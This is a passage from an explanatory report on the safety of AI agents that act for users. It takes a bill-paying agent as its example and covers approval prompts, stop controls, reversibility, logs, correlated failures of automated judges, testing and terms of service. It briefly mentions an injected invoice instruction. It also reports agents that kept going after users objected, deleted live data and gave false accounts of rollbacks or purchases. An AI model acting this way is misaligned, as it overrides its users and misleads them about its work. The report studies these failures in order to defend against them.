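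The drop from 55.0 to 24.2 percent is good evidence that a specific warning at the right moment changes what people do. Most of the drop came from adding facts. Rearranging them accounted for about eight percentage points, which could be chance in a study this small. The better prompts also took longer to read, and slightly more people refused legitimate requests. Half the requests in the study were bad, and the volunteers made only 12 decisions, so people who see one bad request in hundreds would probably do worse.

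For the plumber's bill, a good prompt would read, "Pay the plumber $480? You said he quoted $180. His largest earlier bill was $210." The provider's software should take these figures from the user's message and the bank's records. If the agent writes the explanation itself, a hidden instruction in the invoice could lead it to give a convincing reason for the extra $300.

The user knows things that no automatic check does, such as whether the plumber also replaced a tap on Tuesday and whether they agreed a price for it. People seem to engage with questions about what they want. Claude Code's users reject 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans it proposes, which shows that people read the plans before they respond. Some of them probably just prefer another plan, so not every rejection catches a danger.

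### Asking less often

If users have limited attention, the provider can ask them only about the payments most likely to be wrong. Suppose users who are asked about all 200,000 payments a month stop 30 of the 100 wrong ones, while users who are asked only about the roughly 1,080 flagged payments stop 90 percent of the 80 wrong ones among them, or 72. The 30 and 90 percent rates are assumptions.

| | Ask about every payment | Ask about flagged payments |
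|---|---|---|
| Questions a month | 200,000 | 1,080 |
| Wrong payments that users see | 100 | 80 |
| Wrong payments that users stop | 30 | 72 |
| Wrong payments that go through | 70 | 28 |
| Loss at $300 each | $21,000 | $8,400 |
| Users' time at a minute per question | 3,333 hours | 18 hours |

Users who see fewer questions stop more than twice as many wrong payments, even though 20 wrong payments never reach them. Nobody has a chance to stop those 20, so the number of wrong payments that go through without a question depends entirely on the automatic check.

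The 90 percent figure is optimistic. Yan had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these. In another group, a model approved the harmless-looking actions and asked people about only ten, including those seven. This group blocked 53.9 percent of the seven, so fewer questions did not make people more careful, at least over a session of about 11 minutes.

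If users of the bill-paying agent stopped only 54 percent of the 80 wrong payments they saw, they would stop 43, and the monthly loss would be $17,100. That is still less than $21,000, and the agent would ask only about one question for every 185 payments. Asking about flagged payments is better as long as users stop more than 30 of the 80.

Users will also refuse some correct bills. With the best prompt in the Hossain study, people turned down 14 percent of legitimate requests. If users refused the same share of the 1,000 good payments that the check flags, 140 bills would go unpaid. At the earlier figure of $25 each, that would cost $3,500.

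Another way to ask less often is to let users set rules in advance. Yan tested this with a third group, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach. The rules were rarely at fault. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then said yes when asked, so 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead had a user's approval.

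Yan's study does not establish why this group approved more, but people who had set some rules may have felt already protected. The finding also needs some caution, because Yan assigned the last recruits only to this group and some of the approved actions may have been welcome. Nearly everyone in all three groups let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. In the group asked to approve or reject every action, only a fifth let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. People evidently judged the actions by whether they minded them rather than by whether they had requested them.

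A "never" rule blocked every action it covered, however tired the user was. The bill-paying agent's provider could therefore make "never" the default for actions few users want an agent to take, such as moving savings, and keep "ask" for payments that need the user's knowledge.

### Automation bias

Even when a prompt is rare and well written, users may accept a machine's answer and overlook signs that it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Expertise and training do not remove it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which gave them far more warning than any notice could. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for a randomly chosen group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

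People affected by this bias may still believe they are checking the agent's work. In the study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. Similarly, a user of the bill-paying agent might confirm the plumber's name and the due date and feel they had checked the bill, without ever comparing the amount with the quote.

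*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise an agent while it is running because they cannot reliably catch its errors by reviewing finished work. Approval prompts involve a person at that stage but do not give them the time or the facts to disagree. A provider can test whether its users are checking by occasionally asking them to approve a fake, incorrect payment, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many refuse. The provider must ensure that approving the payment moves no money.

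### The moral crumple zone

When a user approves a wrong payment, the record shows a human decision. After an accident in an automated system, the nearest person often takes the blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and of the company that made it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

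Agents easily put users in this position because they act faster than people can respond. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses reported failures. In one group of 60, users learned of a problem too late to prevent its immediate consequence, and in 54 of these they regained control only after the action had begun or finished. In another group of 42, users tried to step in and failed. In 25 of those cases, the agent continued or escalated after the user had objected. These reports don't show how common such failures are, but they show that a user's presence is poor evidence that the user has control.

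Terms of service can formally assign blame to users. Pandit and colleagues found that all six AI services they studied made users solely responsible for outputs, while giving them no information about how the model works and no control over it.

A reasonable reply to this objection is that users have a fair chance to refuse when they see "You said he quoted $180" next to a request for $480 and get such a question once every nine months. If they click yes, holding them responsible seems fair, and removing the prompt would give them less control.

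A user who approved "send report.csv" as the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon may not have had a real opportunity to stop the resulting loss. A log that records only "user approved" doesn't distinguish this user from one who approved a clear warning that rarely appears. The provider should also store what the screen showed, how many prompts the user had already answered that day, and how long the user took to reply. Anyone investigating the loss could then see whether the user had a real opportunity to stop it.

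## Undoing harm and measuring what gets through

Suppose the user approves the $480 payment without looking closely, then remembers an hour later that the plumber quoted $180. Whether the user gets the extra $300 back depends on how the provider prepared for such mistakes.

### Stopping the agent

A stop command has to work outside the model. The safety researcher's order to the agent that was deleting her inbox relied on the model's response. Shutting down the program with a button does not, and neither does revoking the agent's bank login, which also locks out any other copy of the agent that uses it.

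In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. They found none for four agents that run on their own. On some business platforms, an administrator can only stop all agents at once, so stopping one suspicious payment means stopping every other agent too.

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it. Stopping an agent helps most when a fault repeats. The bill-paying agent makes about 280 payments an hour across all its users, so if a bad update sent every payment to the wrong account, each hour's delay would cost about $83,000. The provider therefore needs automatic alerts, for example when many users suddenly pay the same new account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends running such alerts on the agent's logs.

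Stopping an agent can also leave a job half done. If the agent has cancelled the old standing order for the rent but not yet created the new one, somebody has to finish the job by hand.

### What can be reversed

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. There must be a full record of the earlier state. The person or agent undoing the action must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

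An edit to a private file can meet all three conditions. A payment usually fails the second, because the recipient or a bank has to return the money. A forwarded medical letter fails the third, and no backup can undo the disclosure. A leaked password also fails the third, but the user can make the leaked copy useless by changing the password.

| Control | What it can reverse or limit | What it cannot reverse |
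|---|---|---|
| Stop command, revoked login | Nothing already done, but it prevents further actions | Completed payments and messages |
| Delayed settlement | A payment still on hold | A payment the bank has released |
| Backup or rollback | Deleted or altered data | A disclosure, or a missed deadline |
| Refund or other compensating action | Most or all of the money lost | Lost time, or a leaked letter |

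Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that do more than read data, they placed 115 in the class for actions that are hardest to undo. The ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI help, only 75 stayed the same, and nearly all the others moved to a less reversible class.

Restoring a backup can itself destroy work. In experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased legitimate edits made after the agent's. Merging the versions preserved those later edits if they were in a different paragraph from the agent's, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

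A backup also covers only certain kinds of loss. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps offsite disaster backups even for customers who set up none. Another customer, who had accidentally deleted data with a command inside the database, asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. A reply in the support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, called these "two very different scenarios" because PocketOS had lost a whole storage volume. A deployer should therefore test recovery from each kind of deletion the agent could cause.

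If nobody can restore the earlier state, a compensating action may offset the harm, as a refund does for a payment. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes an older database method, the saga, which divides a long task into steps and gives each step an action that undoes its effects. Engineers can write these steps and their undo actions in advance. Some agent frameworks instead leave recovery to the model, which must infer what to undo and with what data. The model can get this wrong, as the Replit agent did when it told Lemkin that a rollback would not work.

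An agent restarted from a point saved before a payment may pay the same bill again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. If an invoice turns out to be forged, the provider can then find every payment that relied on it.

Delaying settlement avoids the need to recover money. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a settlement layer that holds an agent's payment until certain conditions are met and sets out when the payer can file a claim. A one-day hold would give the user time to notice the $480.

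### What a log must record

The user, the plumber and the provider may disagree about the $480. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a useful log contains, which for this payment would be roughly as follows:

| Question in the dispute | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| What did the user ask for? | The original message, including the $180 quote |
| Who authorised the payment? | The user's approval, with the payee and amount on the screen |
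| What did the agent read? | The invoice as it arrived, showing $480 |
| What did the agent do? | The tool call and the bank's reply |
| Which check passed it? | The rule or judge, its version and its decision |

The agent should not be the only one keeping this log. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent's log lists three emails, but the gateway that handles all its mail recorded four. Nothing in the agent's log reveals the omission. Agents also often log approvals themselves, so an entry saying "user approved" does not prove that the user did. Comparing the agent's log with an independent record, such as a bank statement, exposes missing and invented entries.

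An attacker who takes over the agent may try to erase the evidence. *Authorization Architectures* recommends keeping the log in storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones, and including in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one. Because the log will contain private emails, the provider also has to remove sensitive details and limit who can read it.

Payment systems are adding their own signed evidence. *ActWithin* (2026) explains that in AP2, Google's protocol for agent payments, a signed "mandate" ties the authorisation to a particular payee, amount and checkout. The mandate is strong evidence of what the signer authorised, but *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that it does not show that the purchase matched the user's request.

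*RAILS* (2026), which proposes a settlement system, gives an example of the gap. A user needs a 100-watt laptop charger, but the agent buys a 65-watt one for $45 from an approved shop and reports that it matches the request. The purchase was within the limits the user had authorised, and the shop delivered what the agent ordered, so there are no grounds to reverse the payment through an ordinary card dispute. RAILS would require evidence from a disinterested outside party, rather than the agent's own report, that the charger matched the request.

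### Estimating the remaining loss

Residual risk is the harm still expected after all the controls have acted. For the bill-paying agent, the estimate so far is:

| Controls in place | Wrong payments left | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $30,000 |
| A check flags 80, and users stop 72 of them | 28 | $8,400 |
| Users or the provider also reverse half of the remaining 28 | 14 | $4,200 |

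The assumption that half are reversed may be optimistic. The automatic check found nothing odd about 20 of these 28 payments, and users approved the other eight, so people may not notice them later either. If users stopped only 43 of the 80 flagged payments, the rate in Yan's study, and only a quarter of the payments that got through were reversed, the monthly loss would be about $12,800. The provider should plan for that range until it has measured its own rates. The total also leaves out late fees on legitimate bills that users refuse.

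### Why similar checks fail together

A provider might try to reduce the loss by adding a second automatic check. Suppose each check misses 20 percent of wrong payments. If their failures are independent, 20% × 20% = 4% get past both. If they miss the same payments, the second check adds nothing and 20 percent get through. For two checks with the same miss rate m, the general formula is:

share missed by both = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

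Here φ (phi) measures how strongly the failures are correlated. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same payments.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that a check should have blocked. Two judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5 percent. Both missed the same 5.2 percent, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if their errors were independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4 percent on its own, but the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3 percent, about the rate expected for independent errors.

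In Yang's stricter scoring, the typical φ between two judges was 0.43. At that value, two payment checks that each miss 20 percent of wrong payments would both miss about 11 of the 100, compared with four if their errors were independent.

Similar checks may fail together because their models learned similar things, or because some cases are hard for any model. Yang could not separate these causes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. Using better models will therefore not necessarily stop checks from failing together.

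Adding more models does not necessarily solve it either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges gave about as much information as two independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Using a judge from another company helped little in Yang's tests.

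Combining a model with fixed rules is more promising, provided the rules suit the work. The rules missed 53 percent of a set of cloud-computing cases they were not written for. Yang's tests also did not include an attacker looking for actions that both checks would miss.

### Testing the whole system

Because failures can overlap, the provider has to test the complete agent, with its access limits, checks and approval prompts in place. Watching ordinary payments would take too long. If 14 in 200,000 payments still cause a loss, a reviewer would have to examine about 14,000 to find one that does.

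Planting errors is much faster. The provider can connect the agent to a simulated bank, alter the amounts or account numbers on 300 real invoices, and count how many wrong payments go through. If 28 percent do, the margin of error is about five percentage points. Some of the invoices should contain honest mistakes, because an agent can do harm without an attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public reports about agents, including 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. InjecAgent, a well-known test with 1,054 cases, contains only attacks.

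Past incidents can also become tests. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) built offline copies of 96 reported incidents, each with a matching version that lacked only the suspected cause. In their copy of the Replit deletion, current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs where the software's tests used the live database, and in none of the 15 runs of the matching version, where the tests used a temporary one.

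Across all the incidents, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs, compared with at most 1 percent when the researchers removed the cause. Every incident run contained a known hazard, so these rates don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use. They show that newer models can still make previously reported mistakes. A provider can repeat the tests before each release for $0.54 to $47 per model.

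The researchers also tried adding a warning after each tool result. The warning named the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would delete the live database. Harm fell for all five models, and to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that left out the hazard had little effect. Like the specific warnings that help users, these warnings work only if someone has already identified the danger.

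Outside testers are useful because they do not share the builders' assumptions about what might go wrong. After their tests, the provider can release the agent in stages. A first group of 1,000 users would make 20,000 payments a month, and the $4,200 estimate implies one or two uncorrected losses among them. Six losses would strongly suggest that the estimate is too low. With only 100 users, the provider would learn almost nothing from a month without losses, because the estimate implies only a one-in-seven chance of even one.

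Complaints after release give only a minimum count of incidents, because users don't notice every wrong payment. Public incident counts are even less informative about failure rates. Kumar and colleagues found that these counts mostly reflect who publishes reports, and nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. Reports can also be wrong. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

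### Signs that a test flatters the system

A system can get a perfect score because the same people wrote it and the expected answers. Waghmare and Sufi's software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but they had derived the expected answers from those rules. They say this shows only that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are right. Yang's rules missed about 6 percent of dangerous actions on two sets of cases that their developers had used to improve them, but 53 percent on the unfamiliar set.

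Scoring can also hide failures. One of Yang's judges often returned "review", meaning a person should decide. The judge missed 1.4 percent of dangerous actions if "review" counted as a catch, and 9.8 percent if it did not. A provider should count a question to the user as a success only if the user then refuses the payment.

A small test with no failures is weak evidence too. If an agent does no harm in 15 runs, its true failure rate could still be about 20 percent.

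Even a good test result can stop being valid if the model changes. In Yang's study, one supplier answered 50 of 112 batches of cases with a different model version from the one requested, without saying so. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that any material change to an agent should void its earlier results. It also proposes minimum scores in each area, so that a good average cannot hide a dangerous weakness.

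### What providers disclose

Most providers publish too little for a customer to look for these signs. Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 agents in their index had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. They could document outside testing for only Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. They found no documented guardrails for nine agents.

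The index covers public information up to the end of 2025, so some providers may have published more since. The researchers did not test the agents, so the index may omit controls that a company has but does not describe. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies made substantive comments.

The results companies do publish often cover the language model alone. Only four agents had a system card that covered the agent itself. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes a criticism that developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the model and disclosing little about the agents built on it. A customer cannot tell from a model's refusal rate whether the agent's bank login can add payees, or whether anybody has tried restoring the backups.

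Naming an outside tester is not enough either. HubSpot, which sells business software, reports that a security company tested its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results. A deployer can ask for the full report under a confidentiality agreement and run its own test with planted errors before giving the agent access to real accounts.

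## What the terms of service say

Even with every control in place, the bill-paying agent still makes an estimated 14 wrong payments a month, totaling $4,200, that nobody reverses. The provider's terms of service use a handful of standard clauses to assign most of that loss to users in advance. Most of these clauses are much older than AI agents, and courts in some places will not enforce some of them.

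### The clauses one by one

An "as is" clause deals with the simplest harm, an agent that doesn't work properly. Suppose a user loses $300 on the plumber's bill and asks the provider for the money. The user might argue that an agent sold to pay bills should pay them correctly. In many countries, the law adds unwritten promises of this kind to a sale, such as a promise that the product suits its ordinary purpose. A provider that supplies its agent "as is" refuses to make those promises. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) disclaims fitness for a particular purpose, reliability and security, among other things.

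Providers usually add that they do not promise accuracy. In its *Terms of Use* (2026), OpenAI does not warrant that its services will be accurate or error-free, or that users' content will be safe from loss. Anthropic tells users not to rely on outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". This is also a warning, but it is more useful for a draft letter than for a payment, which the user may see only after the money has gone.

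A responsibility clause treats what the agent does as something the user did. Anthropic's terms make users responsible for everything they type in and for "all Actions". If the agent cancels a user's standing order for rent, the missed payment is a matter between the user and the landlord, and the provider need not get involved.

Some clauses exclude particular types of loss. Suppose the $480 payment leaves too little in the account, so the rent payment fails and the landlord charges a $75 fee. The $300 overpayment is a direct loss, and the fee is probably a "consequential" loss, meaning a knock-on effect. OpenAI's terms exclude consequential losses, including lost profits and lost data, and that exclusion covers much of what PocketOS suffered. Anthropic's terms exclude direct losses too, so under their wording the user would recover neither sum.

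A liability cap limits how much a user can recover on a claim that the other clauses don't rule out. Anthropic's cap is $100 or the fees the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. If the bill-paying agent has the same cap and costs $10 a month, six months' fees are $60, so the cap is $100. A user could recover all of a $50 loss but only $100 of a $2,550 loss. If 14 users lose $300 each, the provider owes at most $1,400 of the $4,200 total.

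An indemnity lets the provider claim money from the user, usually after a harmed third party sues. If the stranger who lost a place on the gym's waiting list sued the agent's provider, the provider could ask the user to pay the damages and legal fees.

Acceptable-use rules cover harm the user intends and uses of the agent that the provider considers too risky. Anthropic forbids people from using Claude's actions to break into systems or relying on them to buy or sell securities. A user who breaks a rule can lose their account and may also owe money under the indemnity.

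Under an arbitration clause, a private arbitrator decides disputes instead of a court, and the user normally gives up class actions, in which many people sue together. Giving up class actions matters most when losses are small, because few lawyers would take a case worth $300 by itself. OpenAI lets new users opt out of arbitration within 30 days and lets everyone use small claims courts. It also groups similar claims into batches if at least 25 people bring them through the same lawyers.

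The details vary between companies. SpaceXSI, which makes the Grok chatbot, last updated SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) in October.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded losses | Direct and indirect | Indirect, including profits and data | Indirect, including profits and data |
| Cap (the greater of) | $100 or six months' fees | $100 or 12 months' fees | $100 or fees paid, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
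| Who indemnifies the company | Every user | Businesses only | Every user |
| Disputes | San Francisco courts | Arbitration, with an opt-out | Texas courts, with arbitration as a fallback; no class actions |

These are the companies' terms for individuals in the United States. Loyal Agents, a project that wants providers to accept duties of loyalty to their users, says Google caps its liability for Gemini at $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater.

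### Two studies of terms

Treude's comparison, published in May 2026, covers 14 documents from nine coding tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Replit. Two researchers separately read the February versions and sorted the clauses by subject: ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and language that anticipates automated or delegated work. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

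They found that each provider gives users whatever rights it has in the output and makes them responsible for whether that output is correct and lawful. GitHub, for example, requires users to ensure that Copilot's suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Treude considers this coherent when a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it. It fits less well when an agent plans and makes many changes by itself, because under the terms, all of that counts as the user's own use of the tool, however little the user decided.

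The tools' terms differ most in how they handle lawsuits. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains all require users to indemnify them, and JetBrains's indemnity covers claims about users' inputs and outputs. Treude contrasts these indemnities with Anthropic's terms, which cap the company's liability. Anthropic's terms also contain a broad indemnity, so the contrast is weaker than it looks.

Pandit and colleagues examined six consumer services from the viewpoint of a user in the European Union. Two readers independently answered 59 questions about each service's terms. In 57 cases one reader reported something the other had not, and in 29 they gave different answers, so a colleague with experience of legal terms had to settle them. Ordinary users would presumably have more trouble understanding the terms.

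None of the six providers gave any assurance of accuracy, performance or stability, even to paying customers. All six reserved the right to change the service without notice. This undermines the advice to test an agent before trusting it, because a user who tested one carefully in April may be using a different one in May. The terms also hold users responsible for outputs that break the provider's rules, and users can lose their accounts over such outputs. Pandit and colleagues conclude that users cannot meet this responsibility because they do not control the model.

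The two studies describe nearly the same allocation but judge it differently. Much of the difference comes from which users they consider. A professional programmer can usually evaluate code, but a consumer often can't evaluate a medical or legal answer. Neither study shows what providers do after something goes wrong, and terms are better evidence of what a provider must do than of what it will do. Replit's terms gave Jason Lemkin little to rely on, yet its chief executive promised him a refund.

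The consumer terms from Anthropic and OpenAI that Treude read were still in use in July 2026. Other documents have changed since February, several of them to cover agents.

### How terms now name agents

A clause about "outputs" arguably covers only text, so the parties could dispute whether it applies when an agent deletes a database. Anthropic closed that gap early, with October 2025 terms that define "Actions" as things Claude does on the user's behalf, "such as software manipulation, data processing, and system interactions". The "as is" clause, the exclusion of certain losses, the liability cap and the indemnity all mention Actions. Users also promise that the actions they direct will not break the law.

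Other companies followed in the autumn of 2026. Under the social network X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 9 October, users are also responsible for "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". X had already made them responsible for their "inputs, prompts, outputs" in January, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to terms. SpaceXSI disclaims all liability, as far as the law allows, for "Agentic Actions", which include dealings with financial institutions. That clause would apply to a bill-paying agent built on Grok.

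Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, users are responsible for what their personal agents ("dots") do, including purchases, and for supervising them in a way that suits the task. Users must also monitor their accounts and promptly report any errors to the bank or payment company. Someone in Geoffrey Fowler's position, charged $31.43 for unwanted eggs, would therefore contact the card issuer first.

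Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* go further and make the customer solely responsible for the agent's actions, "whether or not such actions were intended, anticipated, or authorized". The provider pays only for harm directly caused by its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct. These terms apply even when the agent ignores an instruction to stop. Cursor describes approval prompts and automatic checks as "aids only" and accepts no liability for an action they fail to prevent.

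In the same document, Cursor warns that agents belonging to one user may share files, browser sessions and logins, so customers should not treat them as separate security boundaries. A customer who applies least privilege by giving one agent the email account and another the bank account may therefore not have separated access to the two. Deleting an agent may also leave its credentials behind.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets out what people may do with its models. The latest version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. People who build or deploy agents must ensure that the agents follow it, including when they act "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". Agents that talk to the public must also disclose that they are AI. If a similar rule had been followed, the Facebook Marketplace buyer would have known that an AI wrote "Yep I'm here!"

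None of this makes the provider's software a legal agent, which normally owes a duty of loyalty. Loyal Agents reports that OpenAI's business agreement expressly states that the company and its customer are not each other's agents. The project found no such statement in the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026, but none of the four companies accepted a duty of loyalty. Such a duty would be relevant to the shopping agent that passed over a cheaper offer because of a deal with a seller.

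### Business contracts

Companies that buy agents often get a similar allocation of risk. The law firm Clifford Chance warns in *Agentic AI* (2026) that many agents still run under contracts written for passive software. If an agent approves the wrong payment, the supplier's disclaimers may leave the customer with the whole loss, even if the customer configured everything correctly. The contracts tend to exclude liability for the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause, such as lost revenue and deleted data.

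Suppose an accounting firm pays $500 a month for the bill-paying agent, and the agent sends $60,000 of a client's money to the wrong account. If the terms cap the supplier's liability at 12 months' fees, the supplier owes the firm at most $6,000, but the client can still claim the full $60,000 from the firm. Suppliers' indemnities rarely cover such a claim, because they usually apply only to intellectual property claims, such as copyright.

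Some suppliers have written clauses specifically for agents. Docker, whose software many developers use to run programs, disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does or fails to do and requires customers to defend it against claims by third parties, according to PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*. PromptArmor sells alerts about changes to suppliers' terms, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming, but it quotes Docker's wording.

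Some contracts give business customers more protection. In an older version of its *Business Terms*, since replaced, OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation. The terms capped each side's liability at 12 months' fees, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

Clifford Chance also notes that older contracts often give the customer no right to see the agent's logs, suspend the agent while it is running, or get the supplier's help in an investigation. A deployer should secure these rights before signing. Without them, the accounting firm would have to explain the missing $60,000 to its client without knowing why the agent sent it. A right to the logs costs the supplier much less than a higher cap, so it may be easier to get.

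### Terms that reinforce guardrails

A contract can improve safety if it gives somebody a reason to keep a control switched on. OpenAI promises to defend certain business customers if an outsider claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. Customers lose this protection if they or their users "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". A customer that turns off a filter therefore takes on a legal risk that OpenAI would otherwise carry.

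This protection would not help the accounting firm, because a misdirected payment does not involve intellectual property. OpenAI also excludes services still in beta testing. The bill-paying agent's provider could apply the same idea by refunding wrong payments only to users who had left the payee list and spending cap on, which would give users a reason to keep both on.

The condition has to be precise. Software can record whether a spending cap was on, but people can argue over whether a user "ignored" a safety feature. Suppose a user approves the plumber's $480 after seeing a note that he quoted $180. The provider could say the user ignored the note, and so refuse to pay in exactly the cases where the prompt failed. A fairer condition would depend only on settings recorded in the log.

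Anthropic's usage policy also requires a qualified person to meaningfully review certain AI recommendations before anyone relies on them, in areas such as medical treatment, credit, housing and hiring. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendations. A landlord who uses Claude to rank rental applicants must have such a person check the ranking, and must tell the applicants that AI is being used. Some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim in full, need no review where the law allows.

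Anthropic's rules for dangerous machinery come closest to an engineering specification. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. Limits on speed, force or temperature must be built into the equipment or "a controller independent of model output". A spending cap set at the bank works on the same principle, but the policy does not require such limits for bank accounts or databases, and its list of high-risk uses does not include paying a household bill.

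Cursor's customers agree to use "appropriate human review" before they let the agent make financial transactions, delete data or change production systems. But if a customer leaves the agent running unattended and it deletes a database overnight, the missing review gives Cursor a defence without protecting the data. A provider can enforce the review by making the software wait for it, and a deployer comparing products should check whether the software does this.

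A provider can enforce its terms most easily when it can see the breach. Anthropic forbids users to bypass its guardrails, monitors for violations, and can warn users, slow their access or cut it off. It would have more trouble finding out whether a landlord's reviewer read the applications.

### The case for these terms

Providers have a serious argument that the user should bear much of the risk, because the user chooses the task and the access. OpenAI writes, "You decide how to use dots and related agentic features". Two people might each pay $10 a month for the same bill-paying agent, one to handle an $84 electricity bill and the other connecting an account that holds the deposit for a house. The provider may not know the difference, but the second user knows what is at stake and can keep the deposit elsewhere.

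Defenders also say that some products could not exist under open-ended liability. Anthropic says it "would not offer the services to you under these terms without these limitations", referring to its cap and exclusions. OpenAI offers beta services "as-is" so that people can test and evaluate them. With 10,000 users paying $10 a month, the bill-paying agent earns $100,000 a month. One fault that misdirected $500 from every user would cost $5 million, or more than four years' revenue. A free tool would have no revenue to cover such a loss.

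Finally, businesses can negotiate the terms. Clifford Chance, which advises companies on such contracts, accepts that customers often have to pay more for the product if they want the supplier to carry a fairer share of the liability. A customer who pays a lot can probably negotiate a higher cap or a wider indemnity, while one who prefers a cheap product can accept the risk and limit what the agent is allowed to do.

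These arguments justify some clauses better than others. The danger of a $5 million fault is a good reason to cap liability but a poor reason to refuse ordinary refunds, since the expected $4,200 a month is only about 4 percent of the agent's revenue. The user's choice of what the agent can access matters when the user has connected too much, but users do not choose the model, the automatic checks or the default settings. Bargaining does little for consumers, and Clifford Chance says it may not be possible for off-the-shelf tools either.

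SpaceXSI's European terms also weaken the claim that services depend on such broad protection. For consumers in Europe, SpaceXSI takes responsibility for losses that it causes by breaking its terms or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up. It still offers Grok there, so it evidently considers a consumer AI service worth selling without the full set of exclusions. Other companies might decide differently, and a provider may be able to absorb the extra risk more easily in one region than everywhere.

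### What no clause can do

A clause in the terms of service cannot stop an agent's action. When the agent instructs the bank to pay $480, the bank checks the login, the payee and the limit, but not the terms the user accepted months earlier. A clause that prohibits using the agent for payroll has no effect on a payroll run unless someone builds that rule into the software.

A clause also cannot bind people who never agreed to it. According to Clifford Chance, the harm from agents often falls on third parties, such as job applicants whom an agent wrongly rejects. An indemnity does not remove a third party's claim against the provider. It only requires the user to reimburse the provider, which helps only if the user has the money. If a third party wins $50,000 from the bill-paying agent's provider, and the user who owes the indemnity has $8,000, the provider bears at least $42,000. A provider's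 terms protect it least when the harm is large and the victim never agreed to them, so it has the most reason to prevent those harms with guardrails.

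## When disclaimers hold up in law

Suppose a user of the bill-paying agent loses $2,550 to a wrong payment, and the provider offers $100 because its terms cap liability at that sum. A court would test the cap with four questions, roughly in this order:

1. Did the user validly accept the term?
2. Is the person making the claim a party to the contract?
3. Is this a loss that a contract may exclude?
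4. Does a mandatory rule, meaning one that no contract can set aside, override the term?

The liability cap has to pass all four tests. The results depend on the country, the kind of harm and whether the user is a business. Most of the relevant cases so far are about chatbots, so applying them to agents takes some guesswork.

### Was the term accepted?

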